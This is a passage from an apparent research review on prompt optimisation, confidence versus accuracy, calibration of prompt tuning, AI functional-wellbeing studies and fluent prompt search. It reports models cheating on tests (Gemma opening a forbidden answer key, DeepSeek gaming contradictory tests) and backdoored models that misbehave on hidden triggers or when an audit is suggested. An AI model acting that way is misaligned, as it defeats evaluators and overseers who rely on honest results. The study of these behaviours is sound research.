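Testing on held-out questions can confirm that a search raised a model's confidence, but not that its answers improved. Confidence and accuracy tend to rise together when the model already favours the right answer to most questions, because greater confidence makes it give its favoured answers more often, though it also becomes more confident in its mistakes.

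In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive this for a training method that samples several answers to a question and rewards the most common one. If p is the probability of that answer, the ideal result of one round of training is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the most common answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. Over many rounds p approaches 1, provided the same answer stays the most common.

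A prompt could have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, and a new prompt multiplies the odds of its more probable answer to each one by nine.

| Questions | Favoured answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Right | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 6–7 | Right | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 8–10 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| All ten | 7 right | 0.70 (mean) | 0.95 (mean) |

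Accuracy is 7 out of 10 under both prompts. Mean confidence matches accuracy under the first prompt but overstates it by 25 percentage points under the second. A search that maximises confidence would still record this change as a large improvement.

Accuracy can still rise a little if the software samples answers instead of always taking the most likely one. In that case, the change raises the expected number of right answers from 6.4 to 6.9. The number can't pass 7 unless the prompt also changes which answers are most likely. If the most likely answer were instead wrong for questions 1–7 and right for the other three, the same change would lower the expected number from 3.6 to 3.1.

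### Calibration after prompt tuning

Test-time prompt tuning, Shu and colleagues' method for lowering the entropy of CLIP's predictions, provides the most direct evidence on prompts. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on accuracy and calibration across 11 datasets. With the more accurate of two versions of CLIP, tuning raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% but also raised expected calibration error from 4.43 to 11.6 percentage points.

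Calibration error changed by less than two points on the three datasets where CLIP's accuracy was already above 80%, and on one of them it fell. It rose by more than eight points on seven of the other eight. The worst case was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy went from 41.3% to 42.4% and calibration error from 7.4 to 21.5 points. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that is right 93% of the time has little room to be overconfident.

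Yoon and colleagues also compared 80 hand-written prompts and found that some had similar accuracy but quite different calibration. CLIP turns each class name, together with the prompt, into a vector. Poorly calibrated prompts such as "the nearest shape in this image is" put these vectors close together, while well-calibrated ones, including the odd choice "a toy", spread them out. The researchers measured the spread as the average distance between the N class vectors tᵢ and their mean t̄,

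D = (1/N) Σ |tᵢ − t̄|

Among prompts with accuracy close to the best, the correlation between D and calibration error averaged −0.70 for one version of CLIP and −0.76 for the other. C-TPT therefore rewards a large D while still minimising entropy. It cut the calibration error after tuning from 11.6 to 5.13 points and kept accuracy at 64.8%, but CLIP was still slightly worse calibrated than without tuning.

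In *O-TPT*, Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025) later changed the repair by pushing the class vectors towards right angles to one another. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) then compared several repairs, including their own method, CoTS, on the same 11 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 63.95 | 4.33 |
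| Entropy tuning | 65.19 | 11.30 |
| C-TPT | 64.57 | 5.23 |
| O-TPT | 64.05 | 4.77 |
| CoTS | 65.19 | 4.28 |

O-TPT removed most of the calibration error but also nearly all of the gain in accuracy. CoTS lowers the confidence without changing the tuned prompt's answer. It divides all of CLIP's class scores by the same number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order. CoTS chooses the temperature that brings the tuned confidence as close as possible to CLIP's confidence before tuning.

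The success of this method is evidence against using confidence to judge prompt quality. CLIP's confidence before tuning predicted the tuned prompt's accuracy better than its confidence after tuning did. Tuning improved some answers, but it raised confidence far more than the improvement justified.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* attributes the problem to entropy minimisation itself. Tuning reduced entropy almost as much for wrong answers (0.44 on average) as for right ones (0.50). On a dataset of textures, CLIP's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 0.609 after tuning. Tuning also minimises the entropy of the average prediction over random crops, while CLIP's final answer comes from the whole image. The two predicted classes differed for 20.9% of images.

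The paper's alternative brings the whole-image prediction p closer to the crops' average p̄ by minimising

Σ p̄ ln(p̄ / p)

where the sum runs over the classes. If the crops disagree, p̄ is spread out, and p can stay uncertain too. With this objective, entropy fell by about 0.25 for right answers and rose by about 0.14 for wrong ones. Average accuracy on ten datasets was 65.7%, compared with 64.6% for entropy tuning, and calibration error was 3.65 points instead of 11.67. At least for CLIP, then, a method that could lower confidence found more right answers than one that always pushed it up.

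### Training a model on its own confidence

Other researchers have trained language models to be more confident. This changes the model's weights, not its prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt searches.

Two papers from May 2025 reported large gains in accuracy. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded six models for responses with low average entropy per token, meaning high confidence. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on 30 problems from the AIME maths competition. Rewarding the model only for using the correct answer format raised accuracy to 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the improvement.

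On every test except GSM8K, the models had trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B gained 11 points, the other five models gained about one point or less, and the format reward did better than the confidence reward for three of the six. Prabhudesai and colleagues also gave rewards at random, which raised the 7B Qwen model's average over five tests from 50.2% to 52.8%. The confidence reward raised it to 57.7%, so about a third of its gain may have had nothing to do with confidence.

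In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to be more confident, using ten training steps on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its average score on six tests of maths, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. The training didn't use the problem's answer, but the researchers needed the answer to choose the problem, because they wanted one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Average maths scores could differ by a factor of two between runs that differed only in their random seed, and the researchers favoured settings that gave high peaks, so the result may overstate the typical gain. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average on four maths tests rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%. The score of a model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

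Even in the successful runs, maths scores peaked at about step 10 and then declined while entropy kept falling. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with three confidence rewards. Untuned base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting scores. Models that already followed instructions well gained little.

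| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its own counts add up to 261.)

After 20 steps, the model was solving two fewer problems than at the start, although a test that accepts only correctly formatted answers would show a gain of 28. By step 40, it had no formatting left to fix and was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start. It was also using words such as "but" and "wait" less than half as often. Zhang and colleagues think it had stopped reconsidering its first ideas, which is plausible, though the word counts alone don't prove it. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving, perhaps because it was good enough at maths for its first ideas to be mostly right.

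He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 maths problems and checked whether its most likely answer was right before and after. In 22 cases, only the model's confidence changed. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On a large set of problems, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The model even improved on other competition problems after training on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong.

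Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. In a simplified model with yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of answering "yes" to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. Each uᵢ learns from one question, while v collects the push from every question. With more questions, each individual answer takes longer to settle, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. If it grows enough, the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. When the reward comes from a vote among three samples, the bias grows only while the model's confidence in its favoured answers is below about 0.79, so a model that starts out more confident doesn't collapse.

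A prompt is like v because the same words precede every question, and it has no equivalent of uᵢ. If the analogy holds, a prompt search that maximises confidence could easily end with a prompt that makes the model give the same answer to every question, a failure that mutual information penalises.

Some other failures come from the score itself, so they should also occur in prompt search. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. A prompt could shorten responses with "Answer in one word" and cause repetition with "Restate the question several times before answering".

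The timing is much less likely to carry over from training to prompt search, because a training step can adjust billions of weights, while a prompt search only changes the text given to a fixed model. The size of the gains may not carry over either, since many of the largest gains came from models that were bad at following format instructions, a problem most current chat models don't have.

### Putting calibration in the score

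If a search has an answer key, it can reward confidence only where that confidence is justified. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the ten-question example, the new prompt raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.26, so a search that used this measure would reject the prompt.

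Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) built an iterative prompt search in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*. At each step, the target model answers every question in the search set and states its confidence. Another model diagnoses the wrong answers, including whether the stated confidence was too high, and the method groups these diagnoses into a report of recurring faults. An optimiser model reads this report and the earlier ones, then rewrites the prompt. The method chooses the final prompt using both the task score and the Brier score on a separate set of questions.

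The table shows test results for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 as the optimiser. HotPotQA requires combining facts from several documents, and Formula consists of specialised numerical problems.

| Test | Task score before | Task score after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 55.5 | 68.4 | 0.438 | 0.241 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.1 | 70.5 | 0.347 | 0.174 |
| Formula | 72.3 | 84.0 | 0.272 | 0.129 |

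These are large improvements, but a Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right. A model that always claimed to be 100% sure would have a Brier score equal to its error rate. GPT-4.1's error rate on HotPotQA was 0.445 before the search and 0.316 after it, while its Brier score fell from 0.438 to 0.241. Its stated confidence was therefore hardly better than constant certainty before the search and clearly better afterwards. It was still not very informative, because writing "68%" after every answer would have given a lower Brier score of about 0.216.

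The results also depended on the optimiser. With GPT-5-mini as the optimiser, the task score on Formula rose only to 74.0 and the Brier score fell only to 0.256. GEPA with calibration feedback and the same optimiser made no progress on LiveBench-Math and lost a point on Formula. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' main results don't include Brier scores for a search on accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including calibration in the score.

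### How wording changes stated confidence

GPT-4.1's weights stayed fixed during these searches, so the new wording must have caused the change in its stated confidence on HotPotQA. Some of the edits that preceded the better Brier scores were about calibrating confidence. The new prompts also changed many of the answers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect on confidence. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn that stated confidence may remain sensitive to prompting.

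This sensitivity makes stated confidence a poor score to maximise on its own. The instruction "Always give your confidence as 99%" could raise it almost to the maximum without changing any answers, and hardly any prompt that didn't dictate the confidence could score higher.

Asking for confidence differently might make the stated number more useful. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model evaluates every possible label, reflects on it and then gives a confidence for it. The method picks the label with the highest confidence. Considering the alternatives might keep the model from giving 95% confidence to its first idea. But the method also adjusts the chosen label's confidence afterwards, so it doesn't rely on the prompt's wording alone.

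A researcher could measure the effect of wording alone by keeping each question and answer fixed and changing only the request for confidence, much as Kim and Kang varied the preceding text to study token probabilities.

### When confidence is a safe score

Before searching for prompts that raise confidence, a researcher should check that the answers the model favours are mostly right on each kind of question she cares about. A model that is 80% accurate overall could still be usually wrong on one topic, and the search might make it more confident in those errors. She should calculate confidence over the final answer only, in a fixed format, so that short or repetitive responses gain no advantage. She should also penalise prompts that produce the same answer to every question. If she uses the confidence the model states, the request for it should stay outside the part of the prompt that the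 search can edit, although edits elsewhere could still influence the number.

She also needs some labelled questions, even if the search never uses them. With 200, she can record accuracy, mean confidence and the Brier score for the leading prompt at every step. If confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.78 while accuracy rises from 69% to 76%, the score is working as intended. If confidence then reaches 0.95 with accuracy still at 76%, the later steps have added only overconfidence, and she should return to the earlier prompt.

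Accuracy measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a trend over several steps is more trustworthy than a single rise or fall. Expected calibration error is even noisier because it divides the same questions among several bins. If she uses the labelled questions to decide when to stop, she should report the final prompt's accuracy on held-out questions.

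## Whether other measures move when one is maximised

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a search has raised confidence without improving the answers. Traits and moods have no answer key, so researchers can instead check whether the prompt also moves measures that the search never used. If it does, the measures may share a cause; otherwise, the search has probably exploited a quirk of the measure it maximised. IROTE's reflections did well on this kind of test, since a search on questionnaires also changed the stories a model wrote.

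How far the other measure moves matters too. In an invented example, a model's choices between experiences give each one a preference score, and the model also rates its mood from 1 to 7. Across ordinary inputs, the mood rating is about 0.4 points higher for each extra point of preference. A search then raises the preference score by three points.

| Rise in preference score | Rise in mood rating | Likely explanation |
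|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | The search raised something that affects both |
| 3 | 0.6 | About half of the rise is specific to the preference score |
| 3 | 0 | The search exploited the preference score |

The test needs measures that are not already near their limit, because a mood rating that starts at 6.5 has no room to rise by 1.2. Measures may also rise together because of something other than the trait the researcher has in mind. For example, exclamation marks could raise both a sentiment score and two judges' ratings of extraversion.

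### From choices to a score

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test in a study of whether models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. They call this functional wellbeing, and they don't claim that current models are conscious. They first had models choose between two experiences, such as helping a user with a medical school letter or helping a user fabricate an insurance claim, and fitted a score to the choices.

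A standard way to fit such scores is to assume that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are the scores. Suppose a model chooses the letter over formatting a table 75% of the time, and formatting a table over the false claim 90% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the gaps between the scores are ln 3, or 1.10, and ln 9, or 2.20. Together they predict that the model will choose the letter over the false claim 96% of the time. If it chooses the letter only half the time, no set of scores fits all three results, and the model doesn't have a consistent preference to measure.

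Choices between pairs of experiences show only the differences between their scores, because adding five to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Finding a zero point requires other evidence, such as whether the model prefers an experience to none. Ren and colleagues report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The table gives some of their scores, which *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, attributes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

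| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Writing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User trying to get round the model's safeguards | −1.63 |

Models with a tool for ending the conversation used it more often when the score was very low, which suggests that the scores reflect more than answers to hypothetical questions. However, developers may have trained some of this behaviour directly. Anthropic, for instance, has given some of its models the ability to end certain abusive conversations. The lowest-scoring entry in the table is also a kind of request that safety training teaches models to refuse.

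The study covered 56 models, according to Gioino (2026) in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. It compared these preferences with models' ratings of their own wellbeing, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. Because this agreement was a correlation across ordinary experiences, the researchers also tried changing one measure deliberately to see whether the others followed.

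### Maximising the score with text and images

Ren and colleagues call the inputs with the highest scores "euphorics" and those with the lowest "dysphorics". They made both kinds as text, images and soft prompts.

For text, the method was reinforcement learning. In outline, one model writes candidate texts, the target model chooses between these and other hypothetical experiences, and training makes the writer more likely to produce texts that the target chooses. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B describes warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. With the objective reversed, the text for Llama 3.3 70B describes an AI trapped in a loop of contradictory prompts and forced to cause harm, and ends with a plea to the reader to stop. It is easy to see why a model might choose the first and avoid the second, although a plea to stop may also work partly as an instruction.

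Images allow a more direct method because pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. If x is the image and s is the target model's preference score for it, each step is roughly

x ← x + η ∇s(x)

where ∇s(x) gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable numbers, so many small changes can add up to a large effect. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the search started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of Qwen that accepts images, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image at around step 75, and levelled off near 4.5.

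The finished images look like colourful noise to people, but models described the high-scoring ones as kittens, baby pandas, rainbows, or a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and the low-scoring ones as distorted faces, blood and ants.

### What else moved

Both searches used only the model's choices between options. Ren and colleagues report that their euphorics also raised the models' self-reports and the sentiment of their replies. The figures in *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* are for images.

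| Measure | Result with high-scoring images |
|---|---|
| Self-report, out of 7 | Rose from 5.3 to 6.5 |
| Sentiment of open-ended replies | Rose by 0.48 |
| AI Wellbeing Index | Rose from 79.3% to 96.3% |
| Repeated choices among four options | 61–82% for the high-scoring images, compared with 25% by chance |
| Five standard benchmarks | No meaningful drop |
| Effect on other models | Little or none |

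The AI Wellbeing Index is the share of a fixed set of conversations that the model does not confidently rate as negative. It adds little to the other evidence because it comes from the same wellbeing measures.

For the repeated choices, the researchers gave the model four options without saying what they led to. One led to high-scoring images from the search, one to low-scoring images from the search, and the other two to natural images with better or worse scores. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the high-scoring images 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%. The model had to learn where each option led, which answering a single question doesn't require. But the search had maximised choices between inputs, so it isn't surprising that the model kept choosing the high-scoring images. The changes in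 self-report and sentiment are better evidence that the images affected something besides the measure they were optimised for.

The images are unlikely to have simply confused the model, given its results on benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, conversation, following instructions and programming. A confused model might give odd ratings, but it should also get more maths problems wrong.

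The images' lack of transfer between models is more puzzling. Dai and colleagues' personas worked on models from several companies, but an image that works on one model and not on another must depend on details of how the first model processes pixels. Its effects inside that model could still be ordinary, such as activating the model's concept of a kitten.

The results for text show less. A readable text that models prefer to almost anything else is evidence of which descriptions they choose. But a model that has just read about sunlight and laughter would probably write cheerful replies regardless of why it prefers that text.

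### A learned association with pleasant things

Sceptics can explain both the text and image results by one learned association. In human writing, happy scenes usually involve happy people, so a model that has just processed a happy scene chooses it, rates its own mood highly and continues in the same tone. On this view, the measures move together because each reflects how pleasant the scene is. The models' descriptions of kittens and rainbows suggest that this explanation could apply even to the noise images.

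The scores for ordinary conversations don't fit this explanation perfectly. Writing bad news scored only −0.12, while writing low-quality text for search engines, which is usually upbeat, scored −1.17. Gemini's choices therefore depended on more than the tone of the words. They could depend on what its developers had trained it to regard as good work.

One control that would help separate the explanations is to run the same image search to maximise only the sentiment of the model's replies, then include the resulting images in the repeated choices. If the model chose them as often as the images optimised for preference, pleasantness would be enough to explain its choices. If it rarely chose them, preference and sentiment would have to be at least partly separate.

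Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a related objection in Gioino's article. He said it was unclear whether such systems express their own feelings or play a character by representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Richard Ren, the study's first author, accepted that training could explain the behaviour, but said models also show tendencies that he believes nobody trains into them, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. However, people show this tendency too, so models could have picked it up from human text.

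### Choosing a pleasant scene over a life

Ren and colleagues report that, "in contrived settings", models chose the optimised text over saving a human life. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports a similar result for noise images, from a ranking of 30 images and 644 written descriptions. The high-scoring images ranked above 97–100% of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. The low-scoring images ranked below 99% of them, including an asteroid destroying the Earth.

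These rankings probably don't show what the models would do if a life were really at stake. The model may be choosing the more pleasant of two texts instead of the better of two outcomes. Comparing a picture with a sentence is even stranger, because the picture is an input the model is already processing and the sentence describes an event. The search could also have over-optimised the score.

A defender of the study can reasonably answer that a measure may fail at the extremes and still work in ordinary conditions. In that case, the most striking results are the least informative about functional wellbeing. Qwen's image had passed the best natural image by about step 75, so most of the search took place outside the range of ordinary pictures. The researchers could plot self-report and sentiment at every step. If both stopped rising at around step 75 while the preference score continued to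 climb, the later steps would have raised the score without improving functional wellbeing. Self-report is less useful for this test because, at 6.5 out of 7, it has little room left to rise.

### Adjusting the measure or the model

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to measuring AI welfare at all. They call the practice "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. They take no position on whether AI systems could have morally important states. They argue that researchers can always make a model and a measure agree, in either of two ways.

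Developers can change either the model or the measure. If expressions of distress count as evidence, they can train a model to produce more or fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues compare changing the measure with the case of fish, which count as capable of suffering if the test is whether painkillers reduce their reaction to harm, but not if the test is whether their brains resemble ours. An animal's body stays the same while people argue about the test, but AI developers control both the model and the test.

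They add that a faulty safety test eventually leads to an accident that exposes the fault, whereas a welfare test could miss real suffering without anyone ever noticing.

This objection applies to agreement between measures too. Doctors trust several signs of chronic pain more than a single sign because a patient can't easily fake questionnaire answers, hormone levels and brain activity together. But training can change all of a model's responses at once. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model on about 600 question-and-answer pairs asserting that it was conscious. This shifted the model's preferences on 20 matters absent from the training, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. A single system prompt had similar effects without changing the weights.

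The argument only partly succeeds against the image results. The search used only the model's choices and didn't change its weights, so it didn't train self-report and sentiment to agree with those choices. Whatever connects choices, self-report and sentiment was already in the model. The experiment with 600 pairs also supports a shared cause, since changing one of the model's beliefs about itself altered its answers on many other subjects.

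But Xiao and colleagues are right that agreement between measures can't show what the shared cause is, or whether that cause matters morally. If one instruction in the system prompt can shift 20 preferences, a prompt found by search that moves many measures may just have given the model a different role to play.

### Three tests for functional welfare

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply that measures of this kind can be useful if they predict what a model does. They define functional welfare as the set of welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. They conclude that there was no such state if training removes one sign, such as complaints, and leaves everything else unchanged, but that training has changed the state if all the signs change together.

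This definition doesn't support any claim about suffering, but other people can observe whether a model breaks rules, which is the outside check that Xiao and colleagues ask for. Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests and apply them to Google's Gemma 3 27B. They put the model under pressure mainly by rejecting its answers, without searching for a prompt.

To test whether independent measures move together, the researchers used four: a judge model, Gemma's own ratings, its behaviour, and readings of its internal activations. Each stressful conversation had a matched control with the same task and number of turns. The judge scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10.

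| Situation | Stressful version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles, seven rejections | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests, four rejections | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A critic who keeps changing the demands, seven rejections | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A distressed user, no rejections | 0.58 | 0.00 |

All the measures moved towards distress, but the largest rises came in different situations. The judge's frustration scores rose most with ordinary requests, while Gemma's own ratings rose most with the changing demands. Gemma's ratings also stayed high after a neutral question brought the judge's scores back almost to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues call this a partial pass and suspect there is a family of related states rather than a single one.

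After rejections or neutral replies, Gemma had a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies, and almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Internal readings of frustration and desperation, taken just before the opportunity, predicted misbehaviour: a rise of one standard deviation in either went with about 31% higher odds.

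The judge's score for how frustrated a reply sounded did not predict misbehaviour. This matters for prompt searches because the tone of a reply is one of the easiest things to maximise. Jhaveri and colleagues again count the result as a partial pass. Rejection didn't make Gemma worse at a separate arithmetic task, and artificially activating desperation lowered misbehaviour slightly, by about as much as activating a random direction. But the artificial changes were small, so this is only weak evidence that desperation didn't cause the misbehaviour.

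A model trained to write calmly may seem less frustrated later in a conversation because it is continuing its own calm replies. To rule this out, the researchers gave the original Gemma and five retrained versions the same conversations, all written by the original. Every retrained version had lower internal readings and misbehaved less. One of them, trained on its own neutrally worded maths solutions and on examples of finding and fixing errors, misbehaved in 48% of cases, compared with 65% for the original.

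Jhaveri and colleagues count this as a pass, though most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations. The training therefore improved Gemma's general behaviour more than its resistance to rejection. Only two versions clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both were worse at correcting errors.

A prompt search doesn't change the weights, so this last test needs adapting. A researcher could show the model either the optimised input or a neutral one, follow it with the same prewritten reply in both cases, and then measure mood and behaviour. Starting a new conversation for each measure would keep the model from following its own earlier answers, as models apparently did in Kocielnik and colleagues' study.

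By these standards, the measures agree fairly well for the noise images, and the repeated choices and use of the stop tool partly predict behaviour. But Jhaveri and colleagues argue that a model's preference for one conversation over another is weak evidence of how it will act on a task, including whether it will cheat.

### Offering the texts as rewards and threats

One way to find out is to promise a model the text it should like, or threaten it with the text it should dislike, and see whether it cheats less. A participant in an AI safety course tried this in 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, using 20 easy programming problems whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass them only by cheating. The instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The model attempted each problem five times under each condition.

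| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with successful cheating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Pleasant text promised for not cheating | 99 |
| Unpleasant text threatened for cheating | 97 |
| Note that some tests may be impossible, with a request not to cheat and to explain the best solution | 67 |

The text used as a reward and the text used as a threat both increased cheating by about the same amount, whereas both should have reduced it if they had worked as incentives. Mentioning cheating may have suggested the idea to the model, or the model may have treated the mention as permission. DeepSeek's reasoning described the threatened text as torture, so the model cheated even though it had identified the text as unpleasant.

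The experiment is weak evidence against the wellbeing study, because the search had optimised the texts for Qwen and Llama rather than DeepSeek. In Ren and colleagues' own test with images, models complied with unsafe requests most often when the researchers offered them a high-scoring image and least often when they threatened them with a low-scoring one, as expected. However, *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* reports that the effect was below five percentage points in most cases.

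The note that worked best also mentioned cheating, so mentioning it doesn't always increase cheating. But the note also changed the task by giving the model an acceptable way to fail. Repeating the experiment with a neutral text in place of the pleasant and unpleasant ones would show whether their content made a difference.

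## Whether the prompts found are natural and say what they do

The pleasant and unpleasant texts in the wellbeing study were readable, but many searches end with text that nobody would write. Such a prompt is poor evidence of what users will see. A researcher who hopes to learn from the winning prompt also needs to be able to tell from its wording what it does, and even a natural prompt may not make this clear. Dai and colleagues' crisis negotiator is a natural description of a person, but few readers would guess that it makes a model act neurotic.

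### Trading score for fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, wanted readable prompts that strongly activate one part of a model, such as a single neuron. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt t that maximises

f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the activation or other score, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of its perplexity. A low H means that the model finds the text predictable. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts.

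The best weight depends on the feature and on how readable the prompt has to be, so EPO uses eight weights between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best prompt for each. At every step, it makes 32 variants of each prompt, choosing the new tokens with the same kind of gradient estimate as AutoPrompt. It then picks the best of all 256 variants for each weight. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 steps EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set from that one.

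One test searched for prompts that would make "grand" the next token. The score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "grand" to that of the most likely other token. Thompson and colleagues banned "grand" from the prompt because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. The table shows four of the prompts that EPO found for the model Pythia-12B. The last three columns give the formula's result at three weights.

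| Prompt | Score | Perplexity | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the" | −2.22 | 47 | −2.60 | −6.07 | **−40.7** |
| "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 3.48 | 115 | 3.01 | −1.27 | −44.0 |
| "Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 4.23 | 211 | 3.69 | **−1.12** | −49.3 |
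| "Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its" | 4.87 | 1,481 | **4.14** | −2.43 | −68.1 |

"Grand" is about a ninth as likely as the top alternative after the first prompt, and 130 times as likely after the last. Most of that gain comes with little loss of fluency. The score rises by 5.7 as perplexity goes from 47 to 115, but by only 0.6 as it goes from 211 to 1,481.

Twelve-token excerpts from Pythia's training text have a typical perplexity of about 40, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 400 as within the normal range, which includes the first three prompts. It is also easy to see why the higher-scoring prompts work, because they resemble a news story about a shop's grand opening. But a text can be fairly predictable word by word without making sense as a whole, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing "Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona".

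The results also vary from run to run. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation was 8.6 in the best run and 0 in the worst. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that no fluent prompt would work.

### Measuring strength and fluency together

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) has 715 tasks that test how well a search can achieve both aims. It measures elicitation strength by the activation of an internal feature or by the change in a token's score. For fluency, it accepts only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, since very low values often mean the text repeats one word. On a sample, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings of fluency. The upper limit is still generous, because 9 corresponds to a perplexity of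 about 8,100.

In a test on 205 internal features, EPO's prompts produced stronger activations than prompts written by GPT-4o on 97% of the features compared. GPT-4o was given a description of each feature and the texts that activated it most. Graham and colleagues also tried two ways to make EPO's prompts more fluent. In one, GPT-4o periodically writes new candidates based on EPO's. In the other, a second model rewrites the text around the tokens that matter most. These versions beat standard EPO on 57% and 60% of features, a modest improvement.

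In another 500 tasks, the search must change one sentence of a short story to make a different ending more likely. In one story, a hiker reaches a summit either "triumphant" or "injured". EPO made "injured" more likely with a sensible edit, writing that he "checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". In another, economists judge a healthcare plan to be either "sound" or "rash". EPO's sentence was nonsense, but a reader can work out that the words "shingles" and "fever headache" raised the score by priming the model for the medical meaning of "rash".

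The last ten tasks use models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The trigger may be a natural phrase, such as "lovely blooming flower", and the search mostly failed to find it. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. Graham and colleagues explain that a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole phrase is in place. EPO also failed on a model that gave wrong answers whenever a system log suggested an audit. It succeeded nearly every time when it could target an internal direction that detected the trigger, but finding that direction required examples of the trigger.

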